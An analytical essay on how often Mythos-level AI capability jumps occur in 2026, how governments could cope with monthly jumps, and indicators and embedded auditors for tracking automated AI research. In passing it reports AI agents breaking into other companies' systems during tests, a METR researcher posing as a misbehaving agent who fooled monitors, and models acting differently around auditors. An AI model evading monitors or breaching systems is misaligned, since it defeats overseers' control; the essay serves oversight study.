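A Mythos-level moment must meet three conditions: size, danger to non-users and a need for outside action. Between the release of Mythos Preview and early December 2026, no other event clearly met all three, though one might have.

| Event in 2026 | Far enough ahead of trend? | Could it hurt non-users? | Did it require outside action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA factoring records, September | Doubtful | Yes | Very little |
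| CRISPR-like enzyme system, September | Unknown | Not so far | No |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis refuted, October | Almost certainly | Not directly | No |
| Riemann hypothesis and other proofs, autumn | Almost certainly | No | No |
| Anthropic's attack on quantum-resistant encryption, November | Probably, in theory | Not in practice | Some, over years |
| Secret weaknesses in current encryption, December | Unknown | Yes | Yes |

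RSA, a widely used encryption method, relies on the difficulty of splitting a very large number into its two prime factors. The public record for factoring such a number had stood at 829 bits since 2020. On 3 September Eric Lu of the software company Cognition announced that he had factored an 862-bit number (Cook, 2026, *New RSA number factored*). On 19 September Stephen Weis of Anthropic used Claude to factor an 896-bit number, and *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the factors. Together these results raised the record by 67 bits in one month, compared with 61 bits between the end of 2009 and 2020.

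But neither record required a new way of factoring. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) describes how AI agents adapted existing software to run on otherwise idle graphics chips. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that factoring the larger number took ten days and as much computation as one such chip could do in 30 years. Part of the jump probably happened because someone with a lot of spare hardware finally tried.

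The records also created little need for security fixes. The standard formula for the best public factoring method implies that factoring a 1,024-bit key takes about 30 times as much work as factoring the 896-bit number, and that factoring the usual 2,048-bit key takes tens of billions of times as much. A company with thousands of chips could factor a 1,024-bit key, but US standards had ruled out such keys more than a decade earlier.

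The mathematical proofs easily meet the size criterion, since people had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis for more than 160 years. But people outside mathematics don't need protection from that proof, and they didn't need protection from the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis when OpenAI refuted it. They could need protection from the attacks that followed if someone made those attacks much faster.

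The enzyme discovery does not yet qualify because nobody knows what the system does. People also dispute how much of the discovery was Claude's work. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told the New York Times that it did not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them. Both accounts could be true, but if people steered the agents towards the answer, the discovery is weaker evidence of what AI can do in biology.

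### The cryptography warnings

Two easily confused cryptographic discoveries became public within a week. Anthropic published one, an attack on lattice cryptography, which hides information in problems about grids of points in many dimensions. The US standards agency NIST has based its main quantum-resistant standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, on grids with extra algebraic structure. The structure makes the standards efficient but also gives an attacker something to exploit.

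CIRG, a group of outside cryptographers who saw Anthropic's results from 16 November, explains why the attack is important in theory but harmless at present. Its running time is roughly n^(log n), where n is the size of each structured component, so it grows far more slowly than an exponential. But ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n fixed at 256 and gain strength by adding components. Against even their weakest versions, the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations. By comparison, the observable universe has about 2²⁶⁶ atoms. The attack also needs a large quantum computer, which nobody has built. For ordinary computers, Anthropic found no better attack on any mainstream lattice system, and some of its results strengthen the case for lattices without the extra structure.

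CIRG expects improvements to the attack soon. It recommends that organisations keep moving to the new standards at the highest security level they can support, and that NIST standardise alternatives based on different mathematics. NIST (2026) remains confident in its standards. Following CIRG's recommendations would take real work by people outside Anthropic, but they have years to do it, so it is hard to call the result a Mythos-level moment.

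The other discovery is more serious and much more obscure. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other federal bodies announced that AI companies had found something that affected the security of cryptography already in use. They said it posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*), but the NSA told operators of the most sensitive military and classified networks to speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption immediately. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement that each had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). These weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice results.

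Governments have backed this claim, which makes it harder to dismiss as publicity. The technical chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the discovery new and valid, though not an immediate threat (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptography researcher, told Newsweek that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare" (Paoletto, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

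The discovery clearly required outside action, because everyone who uses the affected methods has to replace them, and Anthropic and OpenAI cannot do that by changing their models. Both companies moved the deadline for their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027. In OpenAI's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography*, six other large technology companies joined them in supporting a faster transition. But the discovery mainly made existing work more urgent, since quantum computers had already made much of it necessary. An executive order in June had set deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important federal systems, and the NSA's guidance lists no method as broken.

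The size of the cryptography advance is not publicly known. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (Johnson, 2026) points out that nobody has disclosed which standards are affected, or whether the weaknesses break them or only undermine some assumptions behind them. A weakness that cut the computation needed for an attack by a factor of a million could still leave the attack impractical, while a larger one could expose a good part of the world's private data. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that some experts saw no evidence that AI had broken modern encryption. Keeping the details secret is sensible, but it prevents outsiders from telling whether this was a second Mythos-level moment.

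Even if it was, it is debatable whether the domain is new. Hacking and cryptography both concern computer security, and many of the same agencies deal with them, but they require different skills and remedies. Mythos Preview found mistakes in particular programs, which their maintainers could correct one by one. A weakness in the mathematics of cryptography affects every program that relies on it, even if the programmers made no mistakes.

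### Biology and persuasion

Governments have more reason to fear a jump in biology or persuasion, because neither has an equivalent of a software patch. In biology, slow experiments would hold back attackers as well as scientists, but an attacker might need to succeed only once.

A jump in biology would also be hard to measure. AISI could let Mythos Preview attack a simulated network, but testers can't safely let amateurs make a dangerous pathogen to see whether a model helps them. They have to rely on written questions, computer simulations and harmless laboratory work. A government might learn that a model did much better on these tests and still not know how much more dangerous it was.

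Persuasion is easy to measure, since researchers can ask people what they think before and after a conversation. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was already more persuasive than debate champions and raised far more in real donations than professional canvassers. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) found that a chatbot arguing covertly for eight weeks shifted opinion by only about one percentage point, while a single, openly persuasive conversation shifted it by 21. So AI may be most persuasive when people know what it is trying to do, which would limit some of the more sinister uses.

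These findings are important, but they didn't lead to meetings and repairs like those that followed Mythos. Governments have no obvious emergency measure against a very persuasive chatbot, so a large jump in persuasion could do considerable harm and still fail the condition on outside action because nobody knew what to do. This is a weakness of the test, which works best where the remedy is already known.

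### Whether jumps already come more than once a year

If the secret weaknesses count, there were two Mythos-level moments in 2026, which became public 239 days apart. Two events are far too few to show that such moments come more often than once a year. If they happen at random and average one a year, there is a 34% chance of exactly one more in the 239 days after the first. If they average two a year, the chance is 35%, so the record fits both rates about equally well.

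It is much better evidence against a monthly rate. If moments already averaged twelve a year, the chance of seeing at most one more in that time would be about 0.3%. Some could have stayed secret, as the cryptographic weaknesses did for a while, but it is hard to believe that most did, because so many outsiders would have had to act.

In mathematics, by contrast, AI systems settled famous problems every few weeks in October and November. In a field where AI systems can practice easily and results can be checked reliably, something like Chan's monthly pace had already arrived, but without the harm that would make it a problem for governments.

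A burst of results in mathematics doesn't seem to require faster AI research, only models that are good enough. METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has doubled, and faster research through automation may well have brought the necessary models forward by some months. But the companies also chose to use a lot of computing power on famous problems, and a model that becomes reliable enough for long proofs can solve many old problems in quick succession. Google also contributed proofs in November, although Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its own progress a month earlier.

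The cryptographic weaknesses fit either explanation. Two companies found them separately, which suggests that any frontier developer might have found them at about that time. If one company's model had found them long before the other's, that might point to faster research at that company. Anthropic and OpenAI are not publishing the exact dates.

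## What a monthly pace would do to governments

When the NSA warned about cryptography on 2 December 2026, eight months after Mythos Preview was announced, companies and agencies were still rushing to fix software flaws that AI had found. So responses to AI can overlap even when the jumps in capability are many months apart. At a monthly pace they would overlap constantly, and a rule from queueing theory gives a rough estimate of how much.

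### How many responses would be open at once

The operations researcher John Little proved in 1961 that the average number of jobs in progress equals the rate at which jobs arrive times the average time each takes. For example, a hospital that admits ten patients a day and keeps each for five days has fifty patients on average. For governments, the jobs are responses to Mythos-level moments. If each response takes nine months and there is one such moment a year, an average of 0.75 responses are in progress, so officials might get three quiet months a year. If there is one every month, the average rises to nine.

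Nine months is only an illustration. The response to Mythos took at least three months in favourable circumstances, and a response that required a new law could easily take two years.

| Average response time | Open at once, one jump a year | One jump every three months | One jump a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.25 | 1 | 3 |
| 6 months | 0.5 | 2 | 6 |
| 9 months | 0.75 | 3 | 9 |
| 24 months | 2 | 8 | 24 |

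The rule only works if governments finish responding to jumps as fast as new ones arrive. Otherwise the backlog grows as long as the jumps continue.

That could easily happen, because many responses would need the same people. Few officials understand the most advanced models well enough to test them, and they would have to examine every jump, whether in biology or encryption, before other agencies knew what to do. Suppose a government has one such team, jumps come at random intervals, and some take much more work than others. The standard formula for the average time from a jump to the end of the team's work on it is

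T = S / (1 − u)

where S is the average working time per jump and u is the share of the time that the team is busy. If S is three weeks and there is one jump a year, T is barely more than three weeks. With one jump a month, the team is busy 69% of the time, which sounds manageable, but T rises to almost ten weeks because jumps often have to wait their turn. If S is four weeks, T is a whole year. If S is five weeks, the team never catches up. More regular jumps would mean shorter waits, but no schedule would help a team that gets five weeks of work every month.

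Measures against one jump would also go out of date during the next. If every company's research went twelve times as fast, the 6 to 12 month head start Anthropic expected after Mythos would shrink to two to four weeks. A single open-source fix took two weeks on average. If only the leading company sped up, defenders would have longer, but its growing lead would be a danger in itself.

Some of the jumps would make each other worse. Three open responses form three pairs, but nine form 36. Most pairs would be unrelated, but a few would interact. Intruders often get into a network by deceiving an employee, so a jump in persuasion would make hacking easier. Replacing weak encryption and repairing faulty software often means changing the same systems, and the same engineers may have to do both.

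### How long policy takes

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. The Act's duties for high-risk AI, such as systems that screen job applicants, were due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission asked for a delay, partly because the technical standards were not ready. The amendment, called the Digital Omnibus, took effect eight months later, on 27 July 2026. It postponed the duties to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws already cover, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The first group of duties will therefore start more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed them.

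International rules take longer still. In Geneva on 21 November 2026, governments agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons after 13 years of discussion. They gave experts two years to write a text and left open whether it would be binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The United States had wanted five years and a nonbinding agreement. Two days later, UN secretary-general António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). That is very fast by diplomatic standards, but at a monthly pace, 12 Mythos-level moments would happen before that deadline and 24 before the weapons experts had to finish.

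The history of nuclear weapons illustrates what this would mean. Countries opened the Non-Proliferation Treaty for signature in 1968, 23 years after the first nuclear test. If weapons technology had moved twelve times as fast while diplomacy kept its usual speed, negotiators would have faced the arsenals of 1968 only 23 months after that test. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calls this mismatch asymmetric acceleration.

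But a government can respond to a jump in less time than these periods suggest, because it doesn't have to pass a new AI Act each time. A general duty to test models before release, for example, would apply to the next twelve models as well as the first. Legislators can also act faster on a narrow problem. The same EU amendment banned apps that make fake nude images of real people, and the ban applied from 2 December 2026, about four months after the amendment took effect.

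Governments can act faster still when they already have the power they need. The US government put export controls on Anthropic's new models three days after the release of Fable 5 because it already had the legal authority, whereas nobody can create a new inspection agency in three days. During a series of monthly jumps, governments would therefore have to rely mostly on the powers, staff and agreements they had when the jumps began. This is a good reason to take seriously Chan and colleagues' warning that the window for action may close, though some kinds of action would remain possible throughout.

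### The November outages

A government or company that falls behind can try to hurry, but hurrying has its own risks. In mid-November 2026 a string of failures hit large organisations, and many people suspected that AI had caused them. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) collects the organisations' explanations.

| Date | What failed | Stated cause |
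|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft's email and workplace tools | A hidden defect in a network fix that the company began installing in the summer |
| 13 November | Nationwide halt to US flights for more than four hours | A malfunction in the Federal Aviation Administration's network |
| 16 November | Payments at JPMorgan Chase | A software bug that affected internal hardware systems |
| 17 November | Apple's music, app and support services | An internal update |
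| 17 November | An internal NSA network for classified information | Routine maintenance, according to the NSA; security patches, according to the director of national intelligence |

The Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that an attacker had caused them. Microsoft said its failure did not stem from AI or AI agents. The link to AI is indirect, and public statements support it most clearly for the NSA. In October AI helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by websites worldwide, and the authorities urged everyone to update. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that some systems, including at the NSA, did not come back up as expected after this patching. The NSA mentioned only scheduled maintenance. Both accounts may be right, since organisations often install patches during such maintenance.

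*Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) said that banks, too, had reportedly linked their troubles to hurried repairs of flaws that AI had found. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) also linked some of the system failures to such repairs. This is plausible, but JPMorgan publicly blamed a software bug, which can have many causes. The outages as a group are therefore poor evidence that AI is already overwhelming institutions. In *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026), former security officials warned that pressure to fix flaws quickly can make downtime more likely if people are not careful. The NSA case is better evidence for this narrower point.

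More frequent jumps in capability would probably mean more urgent updates and less time to test each one, and both raise the risk of an outage. As an invented example, suppose an update has a 2% chance of taking down an important system if engineers test it properly, and a 4% chance if they don't have time. An organisation that installs one tested update a year would have a 2% chance of an outage, while one that installs twelve hurried updates would have a 39% chance of at least one.

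Waiting to install updates is dangerous too. Google said in November that hackers were using AI to work out which flaws security patches repair, then attacking systems that had not yet installed them. On 17 November, the day the NSA's network failed, US authorities told organisations to install another urgent update, this time for Java, which many large companies use. A security startup had used AI to help find the flaw. The work on PHP and Java began to overlap without anything like monthly Mythos-level moments, because models that are good at finding flaws can keep finding them long after a single jump in capability.

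### The case that slow adoption protects

There is a serious argument that monthly jumps would be much less disruptive than this. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue that how fast society changes will depend more on the speed of human and organisational change than on the speed of AI progress. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they object that many people go straight from what AI can do to what will happen to society. They find this mistake among AI executives who predict a century of progress in a few years, and among some of the industry's harshest critics, who think that slowing AI down is the main way to stay safe.

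Medicine is their main example. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but a new drug still has to go through clinical trials, which take years. If AI discovered promising drugs twelve times as fast, patients would not get twelve times as many new medicines next year. The regulator would first see more applications to start trials, and most of its approval work would come years later, which would give it time to hire people and change its procedures.

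Narayanan and Kapoor made a longer version of the argument in 2025, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They compared AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world without escaping human control, and argued that in fields where mistakes can kill people, the use of AI lags decades behind its invention. Electricity is a good precedent because factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors. Owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around them, and they would not have done that every month even if motors had improved that often.

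This argument is convincing for most of the economy. An accounting firm that gets a much better AI model in March has to check it, connect it to its records, retrain its staff and decide who is liable for mistakes. If an even better one arrives in April, the firm may skip the March model. A labour ministry might therefore see one long, uneven change instead of twelve separate shocks. If only four jumps a year needed an urgent response and each response took nine months, governments would be working on an average of three responses at once instead of nine.

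Adoption is not always that slow, though. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) write in *Load-Bearing* that AI is rapidly becoming part of the core operations of American critical infrastructure, such as power and water, and that its use is spreading faster than the ability to guard against the risks. By that argument, adoption should be most cautious in fields like these. Competition and staff shortages may lead some operators to adopt AI first and work out the safeguards later.

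Attackers are the bigger exception, because a criminal group doesn't need a regulator's approval, a contract or a training programme to use a new model. Attackers do face other bottlenecks. Criminals have to launder the ransom, and someone who wants to make a pathogen needs a laboratory. Google's report that hackers were moving beyond basic prompting came seven months after Mythos, which suggests that many criminals also take a while to learn new tools. But even if a thousand groups take a year on average to master a new tool, a handful of them may do it in a week. That is enough for a wave of attacks if victims are slow to protect themselves, whereas AI's effect on productivity depends on what most firms do.

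Organisations that are slow to adopt AI are also slow to defend themselves. The habits that stop a hospital from rushing into AI, such as long procurement rules and a reluctance to touch systems that work, also delay its security updates. Slow adoption therefore protects people from changes that an organisation must choose to make, but leaves them more exposed to harm caused by others.

Kapoor and colleagues call resilience the most neglected part of AI safety, expect highly capable models to remain widely available, and want serious reform of institutions. They also accept that slowing the pace of change can provide valuable time, though they object to people who defend the status quo for its own sake, for example by resisting self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. Their disagreement with Chan is therefore smaller than it first appears. Chan's worry about hacking is compatible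 with everything they write about clinical trials, and they could share that worry and still reject the idea that every monthly jump would be a crisis.

They also doubt that an explosion is close, because they see a growing gap between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their first test of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that AI agents had written. That makes monthly jumps less likely, but it is not evidence of how governments would cope with them.

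### Working in parallel and using AI

Nine open responses might be manageable if nine agencies each handled one. Governments already deal with many emergencies at once. FEMA, the US disaster agency, routinely works on the aftermath of dozens of floods, fires and storms. Chan and colleagues want emergency plans for cyber and biological incidents, disruption of the labour market, geopolitical instability and loss of control over AI. Different officials would carry out most of those plans, so a health ministry can prepare for a biological threat while the central bank guards against hackers.

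This reply works well for the later stages of a response but less well for the first and last steps. FEMA can handle many floods because they resemble earlier floods, so it has procedures, trained staff and a budget for them. A government facing a jump in a new domain has none of these. Someone who understands the model has to work out what it can do, and someone senior has to decide which agency is in charge, a question American officials fought over after Mythos. Those decisions go through a few people, so adding agencies would not speed them up. A government could train more testers, but not in the month it first needed them.

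Governments could also use AI to speed up their own work. If AI made responses twelve times as fast, each would take about 23 days instead of nine months, and the average number open at once would fall back to 0.75 even at a monthly pace. The companies that quickly repaired their own code with a public model after Mythos showed that AI can speed up responses in practice. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises a strategy from the research organisation RAND for the United States to overhaul its national security institutions to make full use of AI.

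AI cannot speed up every part of a response equally. Suppose six of the nine months go to analysis, drafting and testing, and the other three to votes, public consultation and installing updates in hospitals that can't switch off their equipment. If AI makes the first part ten times faster, the response still takes 3.6 months. With a new response starting every month, a government would have an average of 3.6 open at once instead of nine, which a well-organised one could perhaps manage. To do much better, it would have to shorten the remaining three months. Some of that time is wasted, and officials could save it by preparing better. But consultation and court review also let people outside the government object before a bad measure takes effect, and a government in a permanent emergency would be tempted to drop them.

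The order in which capabilities arrive matters too. The cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos told Grantham-Philips and colleagues that AI is not quite as good at fixing flaws as at exploiting them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists early challenges as one reason not to leave every problem to more advanced AI. If a model that can help attackers appears in March and one that can reliably repair the damage appears in June, the three-month wait may be tolerable at today's pace. In an intelligence explosion, both might appear within a week, but that would help only if agencies could check and install the second model that quickly.

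## How governments could see a speed-up coming

A few months' warning would greatly help a government that can use only the powers and staff it has when an intelligence explosion starts. Watching model releases would not provide that warning, because a developer can use its best model in its own research for months before releasing it. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers an unreleased system, Model 2, that was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5 in mid-July.

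If models reach the public six months after a company starts using them, the public is six months of progress behind at today's pace, but research moving twelve times as fast would leave it behind by what now takes six years. The delay also hides the acceleration. With the inputs Chan and colleagues use in their growth model, the pace doubles nine and a half months after full automation. Models from that moment would reach the public about six months later, when research inside the company would be more than five times as fast as at the start.

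The delay could also grow. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 17 expected advanced research systems to be kept in-house, out of public view. Companies would have a reason to do this, because a chip that serves customers can't run an AI researcher at the same time.

Models in internal use may also have weaker safeguards. Chan told journalists in Washington on 29 September that such models "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" (Gioino, *'We can't trust them completely'*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged that some safeguards were off when their agents broke into other companies' systems during tests. Testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which happened much earlier in development, according to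 Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026).

### Fourteen indicators

Chan and colleagues want governments to make frontier developers report four things: how much of their research AI does, how fast their models improve, how they divide their research spending, and whether and how they use AI in high-stakes research decisions. Most of the detail is in an earlier paper, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), which proposed 14 indicators in March. It recommended that companies and outside researchers start tracking them and that governments support the work. By September, Chan and his new co-authors wanted governments to require reports. The Hugging Face break-in and the jump in Anthropic's automation figure both came between the two papers, which may help explain the tougher recommendation.

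| Indicator | What it measures | How to collect it | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of research skill | Whether AI could do tasks such as replicating a paper | Run benchmarks | Real research is messier, and test questions leak into training data |
| Trials of AI, people and mixed teams | Whether people still add anything | Recruit experts for controlled trials | Results depend on the people and the tasks |
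| Staged sabotage | How often oversight catches an AI told to cheat | Run exercises in a copy of the company's systems | A model might never cheat unprompted |
| Misalignment tests | Tendency to deceive, sabotage or exploit loopholes | Extend tests that companies already run | Models may notice that it is a test |
| Compute efficiency | How much less computing a given score needs each year | Compare models trained with different amounts of compute | The best achievable score may not be rising |
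| Staff surveys | How much researchers think AI helps them | Send regular questionnaires | People misjudge their own productivity |
| AI in high-stakes decisions | AI's part in, say, launching a training run | Add a short survey to each approval | Staff may play down AI's part |
| Researchers' time | Hours spent on research and on directing or checking AI | Install time-tracking software | It misses thinking away from the screen |
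| Defects in AI's work | Share of AI output with errors, by level of review | Follow random samples of code and analyses | Reviewers miss errors, and companies define them differently |
| Subversion incidents | Real attempts by AI to sabotage work or hide misbehaviour | Monitor agents' activity | Well-hidden attempts go uncounted |
| Researcher headcount | Number, seniority and performance of researchers | Use personnel records | Hiring also follows funding and strategy |
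| Use of compute | Split between training, experiments, internal agents and customers | Label the jobs on each cluster | Customer demand changes the split |
| Capital share | Computing as a share of research spending | Use existing accounts | Chip prices change the share |
| Permission lists | What AI may do without human approval | Collect internal policies | Approval may be a formality |

Some of these would cost little, because companies already have the accounts, personnel files and computing schedules. But those records can mislead. Suppose a company spends $1 billion on researchers and $2 billion on computing, so its capital share is 67%. If chip prices rise by half and nothing else changes, the share rises to 75%, although AI does no more of the work. Headcount can mislead too, because AI may make each researcher more valuable until automation is complete. The company may therefore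 keep hiring, and a government that waited for layoffs could miss the whole build-up.

Chan and colleagues recommend using the indicators together. If AI takes a larger part in important decisions while defects in its work increase, that is more worrying than either change alone. A higher capital share would mean more if internal agents were also using a growing share of the computing power.

The hardest problem is that equal increases in automation do not speed up research equally. By Amdahl's law, if AI does its share of the work instantly, raising that share from 10% to 60% takes research from 1.1 to 2.5 times today's pace, while raising it from 90% to 95% takes it from 10 to 20 times. An official who saw the second change on a chart might well think that progress in automation had levelled off. Chan and colleagues warn that automating one last bottleneck could speed up progress dramatically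 while barely changing the figures. They also point out that many of the indicators measure automation that has already happened, so governments may have little time to act on them. Tests of AI's research skills can give earlier warning, but nobody knows how to use the scores to predict when a speed-up will come.

### Setting an alarm

Officials also need to decide in advance what measurement should trigger action. A simple choice is each company's speed-up factor, meaning how many times faster its models' test scores are rising than in an earlier period. Alarms would be set at factors of two and four. Each company would regularly run its best internal model on the same set of difficult tests, which outsiders would keep secret so that nobody could train on them. If a company's scores rose by one point a month in 2026 and later rise by six points in three months, its factor is two.

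One month of scores would be very noisy, so suppose the government uses a three-month average and receives it a month after the period ends. In the growth model that Chan and his co-authors use, counting from full automation, the alarms would work as follows:

| Alarm | Pace reaches it | Government learns of it | Actual pace by then | Time left until the twelvefold pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Month 9.5 | Month 11.9 | 2.7 | 5.5 months |
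| Four | Month 14.3 | Month 16.6 | 7.9 | 25 days |

The second alarm comes too late for anything that takes more than three weeks. If companies reported only quarterly, the second alarm could come after the monthly jumps had begun. A government would therefore have to start slow work, such as setting up new testing teams, at the first alarm. If the feedback loop were weaker, with r (the returns to research) at 1.2 instead of 1.39, the second alarm would leave nearly four months.

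False alarms are likely too. METR's estimate had a wide margin of error even with a full year of Anthropic's scores, so a three-month reading of two would prove little. A government should therefore respond to the first alarm with steps it wouldn't much regret if the alarm were false, such as asking for weekly figures, sending auditors to check them and putting emergency teams on standby.

The alarm also needs a fixed baseline. Anthropic's policy, as Chan and colleagues quoted it in March, set a threshold at two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace within one year. METR's baseline period ended in October 2025. A company could be progressing more than twice as fast as either of these baselines and still only match the 2026 baseline. Governments have good reason to choose their own thresholds, because companies can change theirs. Anthropic's August report, for example, lists an updated threshold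 for automated research.

### Outsiders inside the companies

Companies would calculate nearly all these figures themselves, and a company that feared government intervention could understate its automation. This is one reason to want embedded auditors, inspectors who work inside a company with ongoing access to its systems and staff.

In an essay of 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators access like that of its employees, and cited the supervisors who work inside some banks as a precedent. OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar pledge the same day. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear procedure for escalating serious concerns. The assessments would cover at least the monitoring of internal AI agents, the security controls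 and permissions that limit them, and the alignment of the models. To warn a government of a speed-up, they would also need to cover the pace of research, which METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic shows that outsiders can measure.

Outsiders had already done some work of this kind. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes how one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI agent. The researcher disabled or fooled the company's existing monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, so METR concluded that current models would find the monitors very hard to beat. METR probably could not have learned this by testing a public model.

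METR's October review of Anthropic's August risk report involved much less access. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied entirely on the internal version of the report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment low, but mainly because of the models' limited abilities, and less because of its safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

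If the models are safe mainly because of their limits, that is reassuring only until they outgrow those limits. In an intelligence explosion, this might happen before anyone could publish a review.

Anthropic could have vetoed the October review, but it removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. In its November review of the risk report's section on automated research, METR could at least tell readers whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material.

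On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research says that six of its people will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to subvert attempts to align or control them or their successors, during training, in tests and in internal use. OpenAI limits what they can see, but has agreed to let them publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access. A four-month project with restricted access is some way from continuous supervision, but it is a good deal more than OpenAI was required to offer.

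### What the law requires

Few legal duties cover AI developers' internal use of their own models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from this use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also send summaries of any assessments of these risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. The EU's AI Act requires some disclosure of computing power for the systems it covers, which is useful because in 2024 many companies stopped publishing how much they used for the main phase of training.

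A company could meet these duties without telling anyone how fast its models were improving. The month of early access under the voluntary American scheme is little help if the company has already been using the model for six months. Governments therefore still learn about the pace mainly from what companies choose to publish or let outsiders see.

### Objections to the proposals

Companies have an interest in keeping some of these figures secret, because the way a company divides its computing power can reveal its research strategy to rivals. Chan and colleagues suggest confidential reports to government, perhaps published only as industry totals. Totals hide little in such a small industry, because if only two companies report, each can subtract its own figure and learn the other's. Confidential reporting works better, but Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues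 that nobody yet has settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, which makes it hard to rely on private judgements. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the speed-up factor, which would show rivals that the company was moving fast, and keep the research methods behind it secret.

The loss of independence is harder to prevent. For *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko interviewed Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo worries that auditors who are given a desk and invited to Friday drinks will soon be criticising their friends. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Gyges (2026) adds in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has close social ties to AI companies and too few staff, and that Anthropic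 can withdraw any authority METR has over it.

METR discloses the social ties. Its harsh October verdict suggests that it can still be critical despite them, although it based that verdict on a document and did not work alongside Anthropic's staff. Keeping auditors at a distance would also make their work harder. Chiodo himself says that they need access to people above all, because a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none. Rotating auditors regularly and banning them from taking jobs at the company soon afterwards would reduce the danger from social ties. But Gyges is right about authority, because a company that grants access voluntarily can end it when the findings matter most, and only a law could prevent that.

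Companies could also game the indicators. A company trying to avoid an alarm could count routine approvals as close supervision, while one raising money might understate its supervision to appear more automated. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make specific safety claims, which evaluators try to verify or disprove. Cotra objects that companies do not usually make standardised claims that outsiders can test cleanly. This is a serious problem for claims about alignment, but claims about pace are easier to check. Auditors can rerun the tests and compare reported automation with payrolls and computing records, which are hard to falsify consistently.

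Models might also behave differently around an auditor. Researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, found that models adapted to who the user appeared to be and answered more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI company, though the effects were small on average. Auditors who can read records of the models' ordinary work are less likely to be misled by this than testers who ask their own questions.

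Giving more people access could lead to more leaks, and foreign spies would be interested in the inspectors. GovAI replies that embedding inspectors allows stronger security controls. This is plausible, since evaluators who work on the company's premises and machines don't need to take sensitive material elsewhere. A few dozen inspectors would also be a small addition to the thousands of employees already there.

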